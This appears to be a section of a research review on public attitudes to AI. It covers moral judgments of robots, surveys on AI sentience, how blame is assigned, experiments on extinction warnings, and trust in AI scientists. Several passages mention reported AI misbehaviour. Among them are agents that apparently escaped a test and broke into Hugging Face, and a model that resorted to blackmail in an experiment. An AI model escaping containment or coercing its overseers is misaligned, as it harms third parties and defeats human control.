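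Wrongness also differs from blame, which depends partly on a person's reasons and excuses. Komatsu's early result concerned wrongness, and Zhang and colleagues also found no difference between humans and AI in judgments of wrongness, only in blame and overall morality. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, found that people applied the same norms to humans and machines in a military dilemma but blamed them to different degrees. They blamed a human pilot more for refusing an order to launch a missile strike than for obeying it, but blamed an AI equally for either. Perhaps they thought a pilot had a duty to obey that a machine did not.

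Chance may also explain why Zhang's students did not hold the AI to a more utilitarian standard. To find such a standard, researchers compute how much more people blame inaction than action for the AI, and subtract the same difference for the human. Zhang's figures imply a standard error of about 3.8 points for the average blame in each of the four groups. The standard error of the whole comparison is therefore

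√(4 × 3.8²) ≈ 7.6 points

With a 95% margin of about 15 points either way, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points.

People's attitudes to a robot may depend on the options it has in the story. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which a rescuer had to save either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it saved the innocent victim, even though that meant saving fewer people. So people don't simply want robots to save the greatest number. They may object mainly to a robot that stands by when it could help.

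The robot's appearance could also matter. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023), 624 people saw a picture of a human or one of four robots. Before reading about any decision, they rated the most human-looking robot close to the human in mental capacities but the least moral of the five. They also rated it the creepiest, which may explain the low moral rating. Evidently, people can see a mind in a machine without trusting its morals.

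### What kind of mind do people think AI has?

The Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit, has asked national samples such questions in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported one wave from late 2021, with 1,232 US adults, and two from 2023, with 1,169 and 1,099. Participants rated the mental faculties of current AI from 0 to 100.

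| Faculty | All AI, 2021 | All AI, 2023 | Large language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

As with CompNet, people attributed more thinking than feeling to AI. The ratings rose by only two to four points during a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, scored lower than AI in general, so people seem to imagine something with more of a mind than a chatbot when they hear "AI".

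About 19% of participants thought that some existing AI was sentient, meaning that it could have good and bad experiences, and 39% were not sure. Only 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient. Participants gave language models 44 out of 100 for seeking power and 46 for keeping to goals that are safe for humans, but many may have left the slider near the middle because they had no idea.

The sense of threat rose more clearly. The share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% in 2021 to 59% in 2023, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%. In the last wave, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. Those shares add up to 105%, so at least 5% agreed with both. Some of them may have been thinking of people misusing AI, and agreement bias may explain other answers.

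Many people also thought a sentient AI would deserve moral protection. Seventy-six percent said it would be wrong to torture one, 71% said it would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights. For AI in general, the figures were 61%, 56% and 27%. The two versions went to different samples a few weeks apart, so this was not a randomised experiment, but adding the word "sentient" seems to have changed many answers by 10 to 15 points. In the later of the two 2023 waves, 70% wanted a global ban on developing sentience in AI, so people can evidently want to protect a being and also prefer that nobody create it.

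*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compared 825 US adults with 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling the world from a single point of view.

| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

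The public and the researchers agree more closely than one might expect about whether AI will ever have subjective experience, though the public gave a higher median chance that it never will (25%, compared with 10% among the researchers). Most of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, whereas most researchers did not.

Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. People who associate the danger with feelings may worry less when an expert assures them that no machine is conscious, but the argument that humans could lose control of AI requires only that the AI has a goal.

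### What happens when the description changes

In *Why people judge humans differently from machines (2022)*, participants read about machines with different amounts of apparent agency and experience. More agency led them to judge the machine more as they would a human, but more experience did not. An earlier set of over 80 experiments suggested that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. A reader who learns that an AI "decided" to do something may therefore start to consider what it was trying to achieve as well as how much damage it did.

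Describing a machine as autonomous can also make it more frightening. Jakub Złotowski and colleagues showed people videos of robots and told them either that the robots made their own decisions or that they followed human instructions. According to Laakasuo, people found the robots described as autonomous more threatening, and those who saw them were also more opposed to robotics research. Of these results, opposition to research is the closest to support for regulation.

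Human-like features can have the opposite effect. In 2014 Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some had a self-driving car, and others had the same car with a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. People trusted Iris more and blamed it less for an accident another driver caused. The voice may have mattered more than the name, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

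In 2024, Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, written in either human-like or mechanical terms, and asked which of two products they would trust more. Overall, people trusted the products described in human-like terms no more than the others, and the kind of product made a greater difference than the wording.

These results are compatible if the content of a description matters more than how human it makes the machine sound. People have a reason to worry about a robot that may ignore orders, but not about a friendly car named Iris. None of these experiments compared "lied" or "went rogue" with "produced an error", so it is uncertain how strongly those words affect readers.

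### Who gets the blame

People disagree about whether words like "want" and "try" belong in descriptions of AI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat a chess computer as wanting to win, because this predicts its moves far better than studying its circuits would. He called this approach the *intentional stance*. On this view, saying that an agent "tried to get out" of a test environment is a useful warning, because a system pursuing a goal might look for another way out after engineers close the first one, which an ordinary software bug would not do.

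The opposing view is also old. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. Saying that a machine "lied" raises the same problem, because a wrong answer alone does not prove an intention to deceive. Critics also worry that such words could help companies avoid blame. When reporters at the *News of the World* hacked people's phones, its publisher blamed a single "rogue reporter" for years, and a company could blame a "rogue AI" in the same way.

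Some coverage of the 2026 incidents described agents that escaped and attacked Hugging Face, while other coverage reported LeCun speaking of engineering failures, and both descriptions can be accurate.

The experiments give some support to the claim that describing machines as agents alerts people to danger, since machines that seemed autonomous also seemed more threatening. But the experiments don't show that such descriptions help people understand the danger better. Someone who reads that an AI "wanted" to escape may wrongly conclude that it has feelings.

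*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports the most relevant laboratory experiment on blame. Participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether to rely on their own score or delegate the task, either to another participant or to an algorithm that performed about as well as the participants did. The result determined how much money a third person received, and that person could then reward or punish the person who had chosen. When a delegated task went badly, people punished the delegator less if a machine had failed than if a human had. When it went well, it made no difference whether the task had been delegated to a human or a machine.

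The delegators in this experiment had used the machine but not built it, and evidence about builders often shows the opposite. In 2016 Jamy Li and colleagues found that making a car autonomous increased blame for its manufacturer and the government more than for anyone else. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites research in which people blamed an AI less than a human for the same harm and shifted the blame to its designers.

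Describing an AI as an agent rather than a tool can change how people divide responsibility between its users and its developers. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500. The artists had used someone else's code. Ziv Epstein and colleagues later described a similar case to participants, varying only whether the AI was presented as a tool or as an agent. Participants who read the agent description assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system. If this also holds for accidents, calling an AI an agent would shift some of the blame from its users to the company that made it.

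Public blame does not determine who faces legal consequences. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Feier and colleagues mention that some Arizonans took their anger out on other self-driving cars and harassed the passengers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

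OpenAI had both roles in the Hugging Face breach because it built the agents and ran the test, so the experiments don't predict whether the word "rogue" would reduce or increase the blame it received. A journalist can avoid part of the problem by describing what the agents did and naming the company responsible, for example by writing that OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test that OpenAI had failed to contain.

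## Do warnings of extinction change what people believe?

Warnings of extinction make people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, at least in the minutes after they read or hear one. In the largest experiments, which compared people who read alarming headlines with people who read none, the clearest effect was about 7% of the answer scale. Studies without a comparison group report larger changes, which may come partly from how the researchers asked their questions. Researchers don't know how much of any effect remains after a few weeks.

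The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a recent drive by some in AI safety to convince the public that superintelligence could end human civilisation. Jeffrey Ladish, who launched the nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided that the field now had plenty of research and needed people to explain it. He appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary, *The AI Doc*. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, but view counts don't measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

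### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from the website Prolific, and nobody took part twice.

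Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the sets. Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits.

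In the first study, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had read the existential headlines gave AI's capability to cause existential harm a rating 0.28 higher than the control group did. In the third study the difference was 0.25. Since a scale from 1 to 5 is four points long, the larger effect as a share of the range is

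0.28 / (5 − 1) = 0.07, or 7%

The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one step, for example from 2 to 3, and the other 72 didn't move. The third study also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range.

Hoes and Gilardi pre-registered 69 hypotheses, so some results could appear significant by chance. Researchers usually count a result as significant if its *P* value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the headlines had no effect. If none of the 69 effects existed, about three or four tests would still pass by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%.

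The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every *P* value by the number of tests. It is strict and can hide real effects. Hoes and Gilardi's adjustment is less strict, but it still raised the *P* value for the result on the ten-point scale from 0.04 to 0.25, which is no longer significant. The two results on the five-point scale remained significant, with adjusted values of 0.01 or less.

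The headlines probably had an effect, but it is less clear which belief they changed. The capability question mixes whether AI could end humanity with whether it will, and someone can believe that it could but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi realised this after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They call the effect on capability consistent but don't say this about likelihood. The control group read nothing, so some of the difference could come from spending a minute thinking about AI, whatever the headlines were about.

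Even people who had just read about human extinction remained more worried about immediate harms. In the third study, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm would be a catastrophe for the whole species. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 left them too little room to rate existential harm higher.

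### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi wanted to test what they call the *distraction hypothesis*, the complaint that warnings of extinction draw concern away from the immediate harms of AI. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made an early version of the argument in *Nature* in 2016, when they worried that fears about the distant future were crowding out research on systems already in use. The complaint became common in 2023, after the heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction. *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In *Scientific American*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender asked readers to focus on harms AI was already causing.

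Others have since repeated this objection. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that planning for AI's far future is impractical because the unknowns multiply, and that debating real problems is more constructive. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a focus on humanity's survival can seem neutral but steers attention toward imagined catastrophes. The group does not dismiss long-term risks, but thinks superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when existing models already need governing.

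An opinion piece in The Wire Science argues that society can in theory deal with both kinds of danger, but in practice "money and attention are finite", so whatever goes to one is lost to the other. The opposite view is that worrying about one danger from AI makes people more likely to worry about the others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues for this view, citing the Zurich experiments as evidence.

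If the hypothesis held for ordinary readers, the headlines about existential risk should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
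| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. Only the first, +0.18, is significant after the correction, and it means reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051). A fall is what one would expect if warnings of extinction were a distraction, since a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of the world. But the larger third study did not replicate it. That study's published *P* value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is less than 2% of the scale and could easily be due to chance.

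These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers less concerned about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about whether the headlines draw attention away from those problems, because participants rated each danger separately and could give them all high scores. People with limited time have to choose which dangers to act on. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two studies, but they tested the hypothesis with the ratings.

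The critics also worried about institutions, which the experiments did not study. A parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings, and money that a foundation gives to research on superintelligence cannot also go to research on discrimination. Governments have a mixed record. Britain's summit on AI safety in November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced models, and more than 100 organisations signed a letter complaining that it had sidelined the people AI was already affecting. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, covered powerful models as well as discrimination, privacy and jobs.

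Newsrooms do not seem to have stopped covering immediate harms, since existential risks ranked fifth of six kinds of risk in Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos's study of coverage in 27 countries. But they might have published more articles about biased software if nobody had warned of extinction. To measure that, researchers would need to know what governments, funders and editors would have done without the warnings, which they cannot learn by surveying readers.

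### An evening at Harvard

Headlines are about the weakest warning one could test, because people read them in seconds and they contain almost no argument. A speaker at a public lecture has more time to make the case. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's opinions before and after the talk.

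Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be better able to interpret human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys.

Respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as "40–60%". The median answer rose from that range before the event to 60–80% afterwards. The paper reports these medians as 50% and 70%, the midpoints of the two ranges.

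Of the 89 people, 61% chose the same range both times, even though the median rose by 20 points. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it can jump a whole range when only a few people near the middle change theirs. The mean is more informative here, and it rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

On average, the less people had known about the subject beforehand, the more their estimates rose:

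| Familiarity with the argument before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing. The pattern is plausible, since people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But the 20% of experts who moved down were two people, and participants described their earlier familiarity only after an hour of discussion, which may have changed how much they thought they had known.

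The overall rise is unlikely to be luck. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If both directions had been equally likely, a split at least that favourable to Soares would occur about once in 17,000 tries. But the arguments may not have caused the rise, because people who have listened to a speaker for an hour may want to agree with him, or may guess what the organisers hope to find. Kestin and Soares mention this social pressure and point out that anonymous answers reduce it without removing it. A control group, such as an audience at a lecture on another subject, would have helped to separate the effect of the arguments from that of social pressure.

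The audience was also unusual from the start. A median of 50% is ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a nearly identical question, though theirs did not tell them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. That left little room for an increase, and the figure afterwards was 96%, though the share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%. People who choose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be easier to persuade than the public, or harder because many were persuaded already, so the result can't be applied to people who didn't attend.

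### Arguments, articles and videos

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (September 2024) describes a small, informal poll in which about 500 Americans gave their p(doom), read one short argument that AI is risky, and gave their p(doom) again. Twenty percent raised it, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect, a split as uneven as 20 to 15 would still happen by chance about 6% of the time in a poll this size.

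One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, about how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was the third worst at raising people's p(doom), but participants rated it the third most compelling. People can therefore call an argument compelling when it gives them no reason to fear extinction, so such ratings are a poor guide to whether a warning has changed what people believe.

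In an earlier round with 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. In ordinary life, people who hear a warning often hear a reply soon afterwards, so testing the warning alone may exaggerate its effect.

Existential Risk Observatory found much larger changes in December 2022. It showed news articles or videos about AI and extinction to 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed three possible causes of extinction before and after, and on average 40% either added AI to their list or moved it up. This second measure ignores people who dropped AI or moved it down, so random changes in careless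 answers would also look like greater awareness.

The follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. A *Time* article by Yudkowsky raised the average estimate by 11 points, the most of any item. Another *Time* article, co-written by the Observatory's director, raised it by about 4. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Items from outlets that participants trusted tended to have more effect, but the items also differed in other ways, so the effect of trust is hard to isolate.

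Neither study had a control group. Participants in both answered a question about extinction, saw a warning about it, and then answered the same question again. Most people can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. This could account for part of the 6.8 points, but without a group that watched something else, it is impossible to tell how much. The problem is worse when a study asks people to judge their own change. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of material, but some may have said so to be polite.

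In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a longer set of readings. Between January and May 2026, they gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a comprehension test. The packet had excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report of an experiment in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail.

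Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The data fitted a shift towards a more negative view of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change. They fitted a change in confidence in safety testing about 37 times better than no change. The second result is less secure than it looks, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after, and the later questions may themselves have drawn more sceptical answers.

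The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's belief that they could lose control of AI. This is surprising because two of its three texts covered AI systems that seek power or blackmail their supervisors. The before and after questions differed here too, and 97 people may have been too few to detect a small change. Still, the result suggests that a warning can make people feel worse about AI in general without convincing them of the particular danger it describes.

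### What makes one warning stronger than another?

Longer exposure does not clearly produce a larger change when one compares the studies:

| Study | Exposure | Comparison group | Change in belief about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | Yes, read nothing | 6 to 7% of a five-point scale |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | A dummy argument | About +1.3 points |
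| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | One article or video | No | +6.8 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | One article or video | No | +4 to +11 points |
| Hou and colleagues | Excerpts from three texts | No | Inconclusive on loss of control |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour's event | No | +6.4 points |

The hour at Harvard had about the same average effect as one news item. But the Harvard audience was much more worried to begin with, and those new to the argument moved by 12 points, so an hour may well do more for newcomers. A study's design seems to matter at least as much as the length of the warning. The Observatory's articles and videos produced several times the change that AI Impacts found, but the Observatory did not use a dummy argument for comparison. It also surveyed people in December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and most people had probably never considered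 the question.

Comparisons within one study avoid some of these differences. The Observatory found that longer articles made more people aware of the danger, and that length mattered only slightly for videos. But the articles also differed in author, style and publisher, and each had only 50 readers. The share of people who became more aware was 52% for an item from *The Economist* and about 30% for those from Fox News. With groups of 50, the standard error of that gap is nearly 10 points, so the difference between the top and bottom items may be real, but the ranking of those in between means little.

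Adding a date to a warning about AI does not seem to make people much more worried. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable. The study was about unemployment, but if people respond to warnings of extinction in the same way, a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade might frighten them less than one with a more distant date.

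Word choice may matter less than critics think. In the main part of their experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions used human terms, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the others described mechanisms. When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no difference on every question but one, where it was inconclusive. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the effect of describing AI as an agent in ordinary news writing. However, the articles contained no rogue agents, so words like "escaped" and "lied" might still have an effect even if "think" does not.

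Pictures may matter even less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in a nationally representative American survey. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Adding images of menacing film AIs, friendly robots or virtual assistants made no difference to support.

People with firm opinions are the hardest to persuade. The AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* read short texts on AI safety and liked some of them, particularly one by Stuart Russell, but their concern rose so little that the change could have been due to chance. In another project, forecasters who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were worried about it discussed their disagreement online and in video calls. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from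 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Neither group moved far toward the other, so a lack of time with the arguments probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

### How long does the effect last?

In the headline experiments, the Harvard survey, the AI Impacts poll, the Doomsday packet and both Existential Risk Observatory studies, participants answered the last question in the same session or straight after the event. The Observatory mentioned earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but did not check whether its own did. Hou and colleagues also left open what effect repeated exposure over a longer time would have.

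The best clue comes from persuasion on other subjects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a language model set up to change their minds. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. The conversation had been 41% more persuasive than a written message, an advantage of 2.94 points on a 100-point scale. These figures imply that the written message moved people by about 7% of the scale (2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points), which is close to the largest effect of the headlines.

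If 40% of the headlines' effect also survived for a month, the rise of 0.28 would shrink to about 0.11 on the five-point scale. The effect may fade more than that, because a conversation makes people think about their own objections, whereas few remember a headline from last month. But people outside a laboratory usually read about AI more than once, and a new warning may arrive before the effect of the old one has worn off.

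Following the same people for months would help show whether repeated warnings have a cumulative effect. The communication scholar Paul Brewer and colleagues did this with a representative panel of Americans and found that people's use of technology news predicted later changes in their support for AI. The study was observational, though, and people who follow technology news differ from others in many ways. It also measured support for AI rather than fear of extinction.

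All the tests of extinction warnings described here took place before the public learned in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A warning based on a real incident may be more convincing than one based on an argument, or it may add little for people who have already seen the news. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August that heard about the incident, but they were meant to find messages that build support for safety rules. A randomised experiment could show half of its participants an account of the breach and ask everyone about extinction on the same day and again a month later.

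## Why do people distrust AI scientists and AI companies?

Americans generally think AI scientists are competent, but they are less sure that these scientists are trustworthy or share their values. They also expect AI research to have harmful side effects, and they have very little trust in the people who run AI companies. Pollsters have not fully explained this distrust, but their data count against some popular explanations, including the idea that people would trust the companies if they knew more about AI.

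### The technology, the scientists and the companies

A person can trust one of these without trusting the others, for example by using a chatbot every day while thinking that the people who sell it are crooks. People also have different reasons for trust. A patient may trust a surgeon because he believes she is skilled, is honest about the risks, wants to help, or shares his view of what makes an operation worth having. She could have any one of these qualities without the others.

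People rely on such judgements because they can rarely check scientific claims for themselves. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* points out that the public usually hears about a finding without seeing the data or code behind it. Even outside experts often can't check claims about AI, because companies keep the details of their best models secret.

Americans think much better of AI than of the people who lead AI companies. In early October 2026, 46% had a favourable view of AI and 45% an unfavourable one, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). A few days earlier, the Quinnipiac University Poll had reported that 3% of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none at all.

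People trust scientists in general much more than AI scientists or AI companies. In January 2026 Pew Research Center reported that 77% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. When Pew asked about tech company leaders in November, 33% expressed confidence, the lowest share for any group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). These polls did not ask separately about AI scientists, who belong to a trusted profession and a distrusted industry.

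### How AI scientists compare with other scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares views of AI scientists with views of climate scientists and of scientists in general. A representative panel of American adults answered questions about AI in February 2024 (1,555 people) and again in February 2025 (1,716).

Their scale, Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS), has 13 items grouped into five factors: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, benefit and self-correction. Each item is scored from 1 to 5. A higher score is always more favourable to the scientists, so agreeing with a criticism lowers the score. For example, *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) includes the statement that science "creates unintended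 consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Someone who strongly agrees with it scores 1 on that item.

These are the average scores for 2025, with the items phrased so that a high score is good:

| Factor | Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| | Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| | Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
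| Prudence | Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| | Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| | Don't feel superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 |
| Lack of bias | Give unbiased conclusions | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
| | Overcome their biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 |
| Benefit | Have benefited the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 |
| | Have benefited people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| Self-correction | Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
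| | Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 |
| | Act to prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

AI scientists got their highest score for competence. The gap in competence is half as wide as the gap in shared values and less than half as wide as the gap in trustworthiness. Most people apparently believe that AI scientists are competent, but are less confident that they have good motives.

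The results for prudence are more mixed. People gave AI scientists their worst score for unintended consequences, and Walter and colleagues consider this item the main source of the negative view. But AI scientists scored almost the same as everyone else on the other two prudence items. The gap of 0.05 for feeling superior is about the size of its standard error (√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.04), so it could easily be chance. The public doesn't seem to regard AI scientists as unusually arrogant or careless, but may think AI research is likely to do harm even when careful people do it.

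"Distrust" is a slightly strong word for these results. A score of 3 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, so an average of 2.97 for trustworthiness suggests that the public is evenly split or has no opinion. People think less well of AI scientists than of other scientists, but most do not consider them bad people.

Between 2024 and 2025, the score for benefiting "people like me" rose from 3.15 to 3.34, while trustworthiness went from 2.99 to 2.97. More people apparently felt that AI research had benefited them, but this did not make them trust the researchers more. The overall FASS score for AI did not change significantly. Walter and colleagues conclude that the negative view is more than a passing panic about a new technology, though one year is a short time over which to judge this.

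In the newest published wave, from February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center used the FASS items for vaccine scientists and scientists in general but not for AI scientists, so the comparison can't be updated. In that wave, 55% agreed that scientists are trustworthy, about the same as the 52% a year earlier. The scale therefore provides no evidence about how the AI incidents of summer 2026 affected trust in AI scientists.

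### Politics and media habits explain little

Americans' attitudes to science usually depend a lot on their politics. Walter and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in people's FASS scores they could predict from political ideology, and then from ideology and media habits together.

| | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' average score minus conservatives' | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
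| Variance explained by ideology | 2% | 17% | 31% |
| Variance explained by ideology and media habits | 7% | 38% | 49% |

The correlation between ideology and views of scientists, calculated as the square root of the explained variance, is about 0.14 for AI (√0.02) and 0.56 for climate science (√0.31). Knowing that someone is conservative is therefore almost no help in predicting their view of AI scientists, though it helps a lot with climate scientists. Liberals were more favourable in all three cases, but only slightly for AI. Ideology also did not predict support for federal funding of AI research. The best predictor of that support was the belief that the research brings benefits.

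Media habits had small effects. People who followed centrist news media rated AI scientists a little higher, and in 2024 Fox News viewers rated them a little lower, but by 2025 the link with Fox was too weak to distinguish from chance. People had reported their media habits in early 2023, so their answers may have been out of date.

More recent surveys still find only small differences between the parties. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. About 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society.

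### Do people associate scientists with immorality?

Some psychologists have argued that people see scientists in general as morally suspect. In 2016 Bastiaan Rutjens and Steven Heine published ten studies of this idea, several of which relied on a common reasoning error. Participants read about a man who had done something shocking, then chose whether he was more likely to belong to some ordinary group, or to belong to that group and also be a scientist. The second answer can never be more likely, because every scientist in the group is also a member of the group. People who chose it presumably felt that the behaviour fitted a scientist.

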